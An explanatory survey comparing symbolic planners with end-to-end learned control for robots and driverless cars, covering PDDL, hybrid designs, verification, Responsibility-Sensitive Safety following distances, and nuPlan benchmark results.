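# The performance cost of symbolic planners compared with end-to-end learned control

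## What are symbolic planners, end-to-end policies and hybrids?

Symbolic planners and end-to-end policies are two broad ways for a system such as a robot arm, a driverless car or a chess program to choose its next action. A symbolic planner searches or optimises over an explicit model of the world that sets out the possible states, the available actions and what each action changes. An end-to-end policy is a trained network that maps observations, such as camera images, to actions or to a path for the machine to follow, with no hand-written planner in between. Hybrid systems combine learned parts with a symbolic planner or a rule-based check.

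Planners are attractive because people can check their steps, but researchers disagree about whether this reduces performance, at least in driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, write that by 2024 and 2025 end-to-end networks had begun to overtake older hand-built pipelines in driving performance and passenger comfort. Later that year, Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, replaced the learned planner in UniAD, a well-known end-to-end driving model, with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn, and nine of them drove better. Both can be right, since they compare different systems under different conditions.

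### A planner at work

A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action turns one state into another. A policy is any rule that assigns an action to each state, or to each observation when the full state is not observable. In this loose sense a planner is also a policy, but it computes the action from its model each time, whereas a trained network has the action more or less stored in its weights.

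Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) describes the two files that make up a PDDL problem. The domain file defines the types of object, the possible relations between them and the actions. The task file specifies the concrete objects, the initial state and the goal.

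A small example from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) has four coloured blocks and a hand that can hold one at a time. The blue block sits on the orange one, which stands on the table. The red and yellow blocks stand on the table by themselves. The goal is to have the orange block on top of the blue one. The hand has four actions, and the one that takes a block off another looks like this in PDDL:

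```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

The question marks introduce placeholders for blocks. The hand may take x off y only if x is on y, nothing is on x, and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds x, y is clear, and the three preconditions have stopped being true. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, give the general rule. A state s is a set of facts, an action a is applicable when s contains all its preconditions, and the next state is

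s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, the old facts minus those the action deletes, plus those it adds. For the blocks, four steps are enough:

| Action | Facts that become true | Facts that stop being true |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | hand holds blue; orange is clear | blue is on orange; blue is clear; hand is empty |
| Put down blue | blue is on the table; blue is clear; hand is empty | hand holds blue |
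| Pick up orange | hand holds orange | orange is on the table; orange is clear; hand is empty |
| Stack orange on blue | orange is on blue; orange is clear; hand is empty | hand holds orange; blue is clear |

A planner finds these steps by searching forward from the initial state, where only three actions are applicable: pick up red, pick up yellow, or unstack blue. It computes the state that each action would lead to, checks which actions are applicable there, and continues until it reaches a state that contains the goal. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a planner that searches this way and uses a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, to decide which states to explore first. A task with four blocks hardly needs a heuristic, but the test set of Corrêa and colleagues has tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps,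 which a planner could not solve without a good one.

Delivery problems have the same form. In the Transport domain that *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) reprints, the drive action requires a vehicle to be at one end of a road. Its effects move the vehicle to the other end and add the road's length to a running total, so a planner can look for valid plans that keep the total low.

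Two conventions of PDDL cause trouble on real robots. According to the manual *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, any fact missing from the initial list counts as false, and predicates such as "on" get their meaning only from how the actions and the initial list use them. So if a camera misses a block, the planner plans as if the block did not exist, and nothing inside the planner reveals the mistake. Turning sensor data into the objects and facts a planner needs is called grounding.

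Planners for cars and robot arms often work with numbers instead of facts. One of the planners that Look tested looks three seconds ahead and chooses the controls u that minimise a sum of costs for comfort, speed, distance from the path and closeness to other cars. The constraint is x′ = f(x, u), where x holds quantities such as the car's position and speed, x′ holds the same quantities one time step later, and f is a simple formula for how a car moves. This planner is symbolic because engineers wrote the formula and the costs in a form people can read. Task and motion planning works with both facts and numbers, searching for a sequence of symbolic steps together with the collision-free movements that carry them out.

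### Training a network to act

The simplest way to get an end-to-end policy is imitation learning. Somebody records N moments of expert behaviour, each with an observation oᵢ and the expert's action or path yᵢ. Training then adjusts the weights θ of the network π to make the average mismatch L as small as possible, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write as

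minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ)).

The recordings contain few examples of how to return to the centre of the lane, because good drivers rarely leave it. If the network steers slightly off centre, its next error is therefore likely to be larger. The formula also doesn't measure some things people care about. For example, two paths can be equally close to the expert's even though one involves braking hard for no reason.

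In reinforcement learning the network learns by trial and error instead. It produces a whole run of behaviour, a reward function scores the run, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The total for a run is R = Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers of driving systems currently train by imitation first, to get a competent ordinary driver, and then use reinforcement learning, often in simulation, on rare and dangerous situations. The rewards often come from hand-written rules about collisions, progress and smoothness. Engineers can therefore put a good deal of their knowledge into an end-to-end policy during training.

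In robotics, the most prominent end-to-end policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) divides them into a vision encoder that extracts features from the images, a language model backbone that combines these features with the instruction, and a decoder that converts the result into control signals. Developers typically train VLAs on large collections of robot demonstrations, each with images, actions and an instruction (*LA4VLA*, 2026). The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes models that only select from a set of ready-made skills, because they do not generate the control commands themselves.

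### Four ways to combine them

Learned perception can supply the input to a planner, as in the household agent of Albinhassan and colleagues, which operates in simulated homes. A vision-language model proposes facts from images of the home, such as that the apple is inside the fridge. A separate program links an object to its location only when several viewpoints or a successful interaction support the link. The planning stage uses the resulting list of facts and not the images.

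A symbolic planner can also call learned skills. The planner chooses the order of steps (open the drawer, take out the cup), and a trained network carries out each one. Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*, describe a version for mobile robots, in which a classical planner supplies the long-range route and a learned module handles nearby collision avoidance. It is difficult to describe each skill accurately to the planner, because a basic PDDL model assumes that the action "open drawer" always leaves the drawer open, and learned skills are not that reliable.

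In a third arrangement, a network proposes paths and rules select or check them. For selection, the network generates a set of candidate paths y for the observation o, a scoring function v(o, y) rates each one, and the car follows the path with the highest score. A pure check corrects or replaces the network's proposal only when it breaks a rule. Selection is limited by the quality of the candidates, so it does not help much if all of them end in a collision. Yang and colleagues treat selection as a way to improve a finished policy without retraining it. Their scoring function may itself be a network, in which case the system has no explicit rules and is not a hybrid.

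Finally, learned networks can guide a search. Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. In the household agent, each step down the tree follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c · p · √(visits to the parent) / (1 + visits to the branch),

where Q is the value that the search has found for the branch so far, p is the probability that the language model gives it, and c sets how much weight the second term gets. While a branch has few visits, p matters a lot. As visits to it pile up the second term shrinks and Q takes over, so the search can correct a bad guess by the network, provided the value estimates are sound. The same agent also uses learned perception, and nothing stops a designer from combining all four arrangements.

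### Three meanings of "verifiable"

Calling a planner verifiable can mean different things. It may mean that a particular plan is valid under a model: the first action is applicable in the initial state, each later action is applicable in the state the previous one produces, and the last state satisfies the goal. A short program can check this in the same way no matter what produced the plan. Corrêa and colleagues ran the validation tool VAL on plans written by language models and threw out those that failed. A valid plan can still fail in the world. For their guarantee to carry over, Albinhassan and colleagues require that the model describe the actions correctly and that the symbols refer to the right objects. If somebody has glued the blue block to the orange one, the four-step plan above will fail even though it is valid under the model.

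A much stronger claim is that a property holds in every state the model allows, for example that a car always keeps enough distance to stop. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a formal proof that a system meets its safety specification for all inputs, relative to a model of how the world behaves. The paper also shows how much errors in the model weaken the proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability drops to about 37% after a thousand steps, which is under two minutes for a controller that acts ten times a second.

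The word can also mean just that people can inspect a decision, for example to see which obstacle blocked the path or which term in the cost function favored braking over swerving. Shen and colleagues list interpretable decision rules as one reason classical planners are so widely used. Inspecting a decision after a crash helps engineers find and repair the faulty rule, but it proves nothing about the planner's next decision.

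Planners for driving often allow inspection and offer a limited form of plan validity. One planner in Look's experiments returns the best-scoring candidate path that does not collide with the forecast positions of other cars. This checks the path against a model that consists largely of the forecast, so it gives no protection when another driver does something the forecast did not include.

### What a fair comparison has to match

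The performance cost of a planner is the score of the end-to-end policy minus the score of the hybrid system under matched conditions. In Look's experiment, the driving score was 32.0 out of 100 with the learned planner and 41.8 with the best textbook planner, so the cost was −9.8 points, meaning the hybrid did better. The cost was positive for seven of the sixteen planners. Matching the conditions is the difficult part of the definition, because at least five things have to be matched.

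- Perception. Look's planners all read the output of the same frozen vision network, and the same controller carried out their plans. Earlier victories for rule-based driving came in tests where the planner received the true positions of all objects and a detailed map.
- Knowledge from engineers. Nobody can equalise this completely, since a planner consists of such knowledge, but a tester can exclude help aimed at the test itself. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed picks its path with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's own metric. Learned policies can get the same help: as Yang and colleagues report, some developers use benchmark scores directly as the reward in training.
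- Training data. Look tuned each planner's weights for camera-based driving on 120 recorded scenes, while developers of commercial driving networks train on millions of hours. Readers need to know both amounts, and neither system should have seen the test.
- Computing power. The classical planners that Corrêa and colleagues ran needed one processor core and 8 GiB of memory. One of the language models on the other side, DeepSeek-R1, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.
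- Speed of response. Those classical planners had up to 30 minutes per task, which may be fine for scheduling parcels and is absurd for a car. A simulator that pauses while the program computes hides this difference altogether.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

The scoring method can make even a well-matched comparison misleading. Open-loop evaluation compares a planned path with a recording of what an expert did, and the plan has no influence on what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, each prediction affects later observations and the behaviour of surrounding traffic (*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Some tests combine features of both. The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) gives the tested car fresh simulated images as it moves, but the other vehicles replay their recorded paths and do not react to it.

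The choice between open-loop and closed-loop scoring matters a great deal. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gathered published results for driving models with both kinds of score. Across seven models, the distance between the planned and the human path was a poor predictor of closed-loop driving. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean perfect prediction, and with so few models that is indistinguishable from chance. UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven but the second-worst driving score. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which a small network reached the best open-loop scores of its day using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road.

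NAVSIM, a better open-loop benchmark, checks a planned path for collisions, for leaving the road and for progress. Its ranking of eight models agreed closely with their closed-loop ranking (a correlation of 0.90), but all eight were end-to-end driving models, so this is weak evidence about whether NAVSIM would rank a textbook planner fairly against a network. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements between the two rankings mainly to caution. A model that avoids every risk at the expense of progress does well on NAVSIM, but the closed-loop test penalises it for driving too slowly. Compounding errors may explain some of the rest. A car that drifts a little begins its next plan from a slightly worse position, and a test that never lets the car move cannot measure this. Closed-loop results therefore deserve much more weight in measuring performance cost.

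### Why the size of the cost matters

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems in safety-critical roles should come with quantitative guarantees. Their scheme combines a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. Symbolic planners fit this scheme well. Dalrymple and colleagues describe them as potentially "self-verifying", because a planner can generate plans that both reach the goal and satisfy a formal safety specification.

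Such proposals are more likely to be adopted if checkable systems stay competitive. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that developers have a reason to skip costly safety measures, those with a high "safety tax". They reply that much of the expense comes only once, because checking each new system should be far cheaper once good specifications and scalable verification methods exist. That seems plausible for the cost of verification, but it does not help with weaker performance. An operator whose checkable robot is slower or clumsier than a rival's has that disadvantage every day the robot is in use.

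## How can a symbolic planner lower performance, and how can it raise it?

A robot with a planner can be slower or clumsier than its rival for several unrelated reasons, and an end-to-end policy has weaknesses of its own. To compare the two, let V* be the score of the best possible behaviour on a task, from an agent that knows the whole scene and makes no mistakes. Swapping this agent's abilities for those of a real system, one at a time, splits the real system's shortfall into parts:

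V(hybrid) = V* − (E + M + G + S)

V(end-to-end) = V* − (C + D + U)

| Part | Source of the loss | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| E | Behaviours the planner cannot express | A planner that only adjusts speed along a fixed path has to stop behind a parked car |
| M | Errors in the world model | The forecast has a car going straight on, and it turns |
| G | Information lost in grounding | The object list contains a pedestrian, but not the fact that she is looking at her phone |
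| S | Search cut short by time | The planner returns the best path it found in a tenth of a second |
| C | Limited capacity of the network | The car's computer cannot run a larger network |
| D | Limited data or training | The recordings contain very few skids |
| U | Situations unlike the training data | The network meets its first tram |

Whatever the cameras cannot see costs both systems something, and it counts under G for the hybrid and under C for the network. The performance cost of the planner is then

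V(end-to-end) − V(hybrid) = (E + M + G + S) − (C + D + U),

so the hybrid wins whenever its four losses add up to less than the network's three.

A chess program has the exact rules and position and can consider every legal move, so S is the only term left on the planner's side of the sum. With a crumpled shirt, E, M and G are all large, because nobody has a short list of facts that describes how the cloth lies or an accurate formula for how it moves. A network with enough demonstrations should therefore do better than the planner.

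Driving is an intermediate case, where a symbolic planner can help or hurt in different scenarios of the same benchmark. In Look's experiment, the best textbook planner scored 18.8 points higher than the learned one in scenarios with a stationary car, which is easy to model. It had no advantage when another car steered straight at it, because the forecasts did not include the turn (a case of M). It also left its route more often in turns, because the perception network often missed the branch of road that the route took (a case of G).

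These parts interact, and some can be negative. A longer search, for instance, can make results worse. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only how many steps ahead a planner with a learned world model looked. At 20 steps, results on three of four control tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the usual setting, and planning took more than three times as long. Each extra step adds some prediction error, so a planner with a poor model may do better if a time limit cuts its search short.

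### The network's losses from rare cases

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, describe a similar trade-off between bias, which is error from what a system cannot represent, and variance, which is error from learning on a limited sample. An engineered system has some bias, because its list of objects leaves things out, but it has lower variance. Both men work for Mobileye, which sells engineered driving systems, so they have a stake in this argument. They concede that end-to-end networks have bias too, because a network has to fit on the computer in the car.

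Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue against relying on data alone because rare failures would take years to find and fix. If a network fails in a thousand different situations, each of which comes up once in a billion hours of driving, it fails once per million hours. To reduce that to once per ten million hours, developers have to fix 900 of the thousand. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, meets about one such failure a day, so Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that the work would take around three years, even if every fix works and breaks nothing else. It would be closer to six, because the remaining failures turn up less often as developers fix the others. But they admit that nobody knows how real failures are distributed, and the estimate depends entirely on that.

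Rare cases may also be hard to learn from even when they do turn up. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, analyse a small network trained on recordings in which common situations have two equally correct answers, but only one is shown at a time. After T training steps, a situation with probability p has contributed a signal proportional to pT, while the random noise from the common situations has grown in proportion to √T. T has to grow with 1/p² for the signal to stand out, so a situation that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much training. The derivation covers a network with one hidden layer and a very simple training method. It gives a reason to expect D to be large for rare events, but it doesn't measure D in any real car.

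### Why a restriction can raise the score

Rules and planners restrict what a system may do, and a restriction can never raise the best achievable score. If Π is the set of all behaviours and Π′ is a part of it, then

max V(π) over Π′ ≤ max V(π) over Π,

because the best behaviour in Π′ is also in Π. A system that always found the best behaviour would gain nothing from rules. Real systems choose whatever looks best in a model or on a set of recordings, and some behaviours look much better than they are.

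Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the lane, and the planner's model leaves out the possibility that the driver opens the door.

| Behaviour | Score in the model | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the van at speed | 90 | 20 |
| Creep past the van | 60 | 80 |
| Wait behind the van | 70 | 70 |

The planner passes a stopped van at speed and scores 20. Adding the rule "never pass a stopped van" lowers the best achievable score from 80 to 70, because it also forbids passing slowly, but raises the planner's actual score from 20 to 70.

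Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. Let V be the true value of a behaviour and V̂ its value in the model. Let π be the best behaviour of all, ρ the best one that the restriction permits, and ρ̂ the permitted one that looks best in the model, which is what the planner will do. Then

V(π) − V(ρ̂) ≤ [V(π) − V(ρ)] + 2 · max |V(p) − V̂(p)|,

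where the maximum runs over all permitted behaviours p. The term in brackets is the price of the restriction (E in the sum above), and the last term limits the damage from model error. The factor 2 appears because the planner can overrate ρ̂ and underrate ρ at the same time. A tighter restriction raises the first term and can only lower the second. In the van example, the rule takes the first term from 0 to 10 and the second from 140 to 0.

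The formula also shows that a restriction is useless if it still permits the behaviours with the largest model errors, because the second term does not change and the system gives up other behaviours for no benefit. A good rule has to remove behaviours that the system overrates, so engineers need some idea of where the model is wrong before they can write one.

With more data, the second term shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, and the best restriction becomes looser. Arumugam and colleagues checked this on random decision problems with ten states and two actions. They gave a planner a model estimated from 5 to 50 short recorded runs and restricted it either by giving less weight to the distant future or by making it plan for a certain share of its actions being random. In both cases a moderate restriction worked best, and the best restriction was weaker when there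 were more recordings. These are toy problems, but the theorem holds for any model, including one that engineers wrote by hand.

A restriction lowers performance least when it forbids only actions that could never have worked. Albinhassan and colleagues restricted a 27-billion-parameter language model to actions whose preconditions held and changed nothing else. Its success rate on household tasks in the simulator VirtualHome rose from 61.0% to 98.5%. E was practically zero here, because an inapplicable action achieves nothing. In ALFWorld, a harder set of household tasks, the same restriction raised success only from 15.4% to 32.3%, because the model often chose actions that were possible but didn't help. Adding search to the restriction raised success to 95.5%.

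### The cost of a safe following distance

Safety guarantees usually restrict behaviour much more than this. A well-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed as a check on any driving system, whether or not it has learned parts. Its first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. The rear car has to keep enough distance to stop even if the front car brakes hard without warning:

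d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may still be accelerating, at up to a. Afterwards it brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at b_f at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

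Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car has a response time of 0.5 s and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Before it reacts, the rear car covers up to 10.4 m and reaches up to 21.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops within 25 m. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. If the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², its braking distance halves to 28.9 m and the safe distance drops to about 14 m.

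To see what this means for traffic, convert the gap into a flow. The number of cars per metre of lane is 1 / (car length + gap), as in *From Behavioral Psychology to Acceleration Modeling* (2014), and multiplying by speed gives the number that pass a point each second. With cars 5 m long:

| Rear car brakes at least at | Front car brakes at most at | Safe gap | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
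| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14.3 m | 3,740 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | 1,500 |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 68.2 m | 980 |

These flows are upper limits because they assume every car keeps exactly the minimum gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention the extreme case in the last row, where the front car could stop instantly and the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary.

All three rows use the same formula and the same check, which compares two numbers and takes a computer almost no time. The assumptions about braking account for the whole difference in how many cars a lane can carry, a factor of nearly four. Faster electronics would help less than a better assumption about the brakes, since cutting the response time to 0.1 s in the middle row would still leave a gap of 28.5 m.

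Whether 43 m counts as a loss depends on the comparison. It is about 2.2 seconds of driving, so a driver who follows the two-second rule would hardly notice the difference. Compared with a learned policy that follows at one second, the same car leaves more than twice the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the braking values, because any choice trades safety against the flow of traffic.

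No single choice works everywhere, though, because a following distance that is safe in the worst conditions is too long for normal driving. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) calculates the safe following distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s under many combinations of braking ability. It ranges from 1.4 m, for a rear car with excellent brakes behind one that can hardly brake, to 727 m, for a rear car on ice behind one with excellent grip.

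### What a guarantee does not cover

The formula is proved by induction over time. While the gap is at least d, the rear car doesn't have to respond. Once the gap falls below d, it does, and braking at b_r is enough to avoid a crash because the gap was still safe a moment earlier. When the gap is safe again, the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of this part of RSS, so the logic is sound and any failure has to come from outside it.

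Perception can be wrong. The check compares d with the distance the car has measured, so it cannot be applied to a car that the sensors miss. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) list sensing errors, hardware failures and software bugs as causes of accidents that would remain even if every car followed the rules. They assume that such failures affect fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations and conclude that at least 99% of accidents would disappear. They give no measurement to support the assumption, and they add that a driverless car would need to do far better. The household agent of Albinhassan and colleagues also failed some tasks because it missed a small object, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop.

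The model can also be wrong. Koopman and colleagues list events that break the assumptions of RSS: brakes that fade from overheating, a boulder that stops the front car faster than its brakes could, a leading car that swerves to reveal a much slower one, and a road that suddenly becomes slippery, for example from a lorry's spilled load. They also found a gap in the formula. The 2017 proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. If the rear car has better brakes, the two can collide while braking even though the formula puts their final stopping points safely apart. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case, which the example above does not need because its cars have equal brakes.

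A planner can also fail to prevent harms that its rules or a benchmark's score leave out. RSS guarantees only that a car will never cause an accident. A car boxed in on a busy motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it, and the rules count this as the neighbour's fault. Look's planners drove in a simulator whose score ignores the direction of traffic, so they lost no points for using the oncoming lane. In another benchmark that does penalise this, their paths lost points for cutting corners through that lane.

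End-to-end policies also have all these weaknesses, and they provide no guarantee to compensate. They may have a small advantage in avoiding harms that no written rule covers, since a network that imitates people can learn courteous behavior that nobody thought to specify. But it learns bad habits in the same way. According to Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, Tesla had to remove drivers who rolled through stop signs from its training data.

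### Can engineers measure and monitor these limits separately?

Defenders of guarantees reply that a known gap is manageable. If the proof covers the decision, engineers can measure how often perception fails, monitor whether the model's assumptions hold, and combine the results.

The attraction is that this could take much less testing. To show that a car has fewer than one fatal accident per billion hours by driving it, a company needs on the order of a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that it would have to start again after every change to the software. An earlier paper offers a shortcut. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, consider a system that fails only if T separate parts fail together. If the failure of some parts makes the failure of another at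 most c times likelier, then

P(all fail) ≤ cᵀ · P(part 1 fails) · … · P(part T fails).

If three parts each fail once in a million cases and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A few million test cases per part are enough to establish this bound.

The result depends on c, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume its value. Suppose that dense fog or low sun makes all three parts fail at once in one case out of ten million. Each part could still have a failure rate of one in a million, but the chance of a joint failure would be at least 10⁻⁷, tens of billions of times the bound. Measuring c directly is hardly easier than the original task, because a tester would need around a million failures of one part to see how often a second fails with it, and that takes about 10¹² cases. The argument shows that independent parts are worth having, but not that a given camera and radar are independent.

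Tracing a failure to the part that caused it works well in simple settings. Albinhassan and colleagues traced each failed task to its earliest cause. Averaged over three sizes of model, 2.3% of tasks in VirtualHome and 4.5% in ALFWorld failed because the agent had a wrong or incomplete picture of the home, and only 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed after that stage. A developer can conclude from this that the cameras need work. The cause is much harder to identify in driving. UniAD's learned planner hit a car in 182 of Look's test runs. In 31 of them, a textbook planner with the same perception completed the route, so the learned planner was at fault. In 131, both planners hit a car, so either perception or planning could be to blame. Running the planners on the simulator's true object positions would help separate the two, but Look has not yet done this.

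Accurate measurements of each part may not predict how well the parts work together. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned world model on a navigation task. The version that best predicted the next step was the worst for planning over a long distance, possibly because a more accurate model gives the planner sharper preferences, which push it towards extreme actions. The result is tentative, because the paper compares only three versions, and they also differed in how much history they had access to.

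Monitoring is more promising, provided the warning comes early enough. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow regions, such as a flat dry motorway or a hill with patches of ice, and proving a safe distance for each. A separate component estimates which region the car is in, so all the uncertainty is in that estimate. This could remove most of the extra distance that worst-case assumptions require. At 25 m/s, two cars with good brakes on a dry road need about 40 m between them, compared with 727 m under those assumptions.

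But a car might keep a 14.3 m gap calculated for braking at 8 m/s² when worn brakes have reduced its actual braking to 4 m/s². If the car in front brakes hard, the rear car hits it two seconds later, still going about 11.5 m/s (42 km/h) faster. A monitor that compares expected with actual braking would detect the fault when the rear car starts to brake, about a second and a half before the impact, which is too late for the brakes to prevent it. The fault has to be detected earlier, which is why Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars test their brakes from time to time while driving.

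A monitor compares the car's behaviour with written properties, so it cannot detect harms that no written property covers. Engineers learn about these harms from accidents, near misses and complaints, and then add a rule. Each new rule restricts the planner a little more. Whether it raises or lowers the score depends on how often the planner was wrong to choose the behaviour the rule forbids.

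## Which drives better in simulation when perception is perfect?

A simulator can give every planner the true positions of all nearby cars and pedestrians. This removes most of the loss from grounding (G), so the scores mainly reflect the quality of the decisions. A widely used benchmark of this kind is nuPlan. Its learned planners get the same object list and map as the rule-based ones, which makes their task easier than driving from camera images, but they still choose a path without a hand-written planner. The main rule-based planners on nuPlan have no learned parts, so the performance cost here is the learned planner's score minus the rule-based planner's.

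### How nuPlan scores a drive

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) introduce nuPlan in *Towards learning-based planning*. They built it from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Their software labelled the road users afterwards, using sensor data from before and after each moment, so the positions are far more accurate than a car could compute while driving. They left out driving at night and in heavy rain, when the labels would have been worse.

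In each 15-second test, the planner receives the positions, the traffic lights, a detailed map and a route, and returns a path for the next eight seconds. A standard controller steers the simulated car along this path, and the planner replans every tenth of a second. In non-reactive mode, the other cars replay their recorded movements, even if they hit the tested car. In reactive mode, they adjust their speed to whatever is ahead of them in their lane. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements in both modes.

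The closed-loop score for one test is

score = (product of the multipliers) × (5 · time to collision + 5 · progress + 4 · speed limit + 2 · comfort) / 16,

where every term lies between 0 and 1. The multipliers punish serious failures. Causing a crash with a road user or leaving the road sets the whole score to 0, as does covering less than a fifth of the distance that the human driver covered. Hitting a traffic cone halves it. Suppose a car covers 80% of the human's distance and does everything else perfectly. It scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 2) / 16, or 94 out of 100. If it also clips a cone it gets 47, and if it hits a cyclist it gets nothing. Most researchers report the average over Val14, a set of 1,118 tests of 14 types.

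### The Intelligent Driver Model and PDM-Closed

The rule that moves the other cars in reactive mode is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that can also drive the tested car. It follows the centre line of the lane and sets the acceleration to

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s₀ + vT + v · Δv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv how fast that gap is closing. The desired gap s\* grows with speed and grows a lot when the car ahead is slower. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) list the settings in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*: a minimum gap s₀ of 1 m, a time gap T of 1.5 s, an acceleration a of 1 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate b of 3 m/s².

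Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s, with a target speed of 15 m/s, and another car is 20 m ahead. If both have the same speed, the desired gap is 16 m and the car accelerates at only 0.16 m/s². If the other car is standing still, the desired gap rises to about 45 m and the car brakes at 4.2 m/s². The planner does only this calculation, so it ignores cars in neighbouring lanes and never changes lanes.

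Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, turned this rule into a much better planner, PDM-Closed, which works in six steps:

1. Search the map for the shortest sequence of lanes along the route and take their centre line.
2. Forecast that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction.
3. Generate 15 candidate paths by running the IDM with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, on three lines: the centre line and one metre to either side.
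4. Simulate four seconds of each candidate, with a copy of nuPlan's own controller and car model.
5. Score the results for collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and so on.
6. Follow the best candidate, or brake as hard as possible if even that one would crash within two seconds.

In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92 on Val14. Its score fell to 89 without the sideways offsets, 88 without the choice of speeds, and 86 without the forecasts. These reduced versions still scored well above the plain IDM's 77, so even a crude simulation of a few options added about ten points.

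### The 2023 results, and why open-loop scores reversed them

Dauner and colleagues compared these planners with several learned ones, all trained by imitation on about 177,000 recorded scenes.

| Planner | Type | Closed-loop, reactive | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
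| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| Replay of the human's path | – | 80 | 94 | 100 |

The symbolic planner PDM-Closed scored 20 points higher than PlanCNN, the best learned planner, and even a formula more than twenty years old beat every learned planner. The human drive in the last row is a recording, so it can't respond when the simulated traffic behaves differently. It scores 94 when the traffic also follows the recording and 80 when it doesn't, so the comparison doesn't show that PDM-Closed drives better than people.

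Urban Driver's result partly reflects how it was trained. Karnchanachari and colleagues added artificially altered recordings to its training data to prepare it for situations that good drivers rarely get into. Their version scored 68 and 67 in the two modes, less than ten points below the IDM instead of more than twenty.

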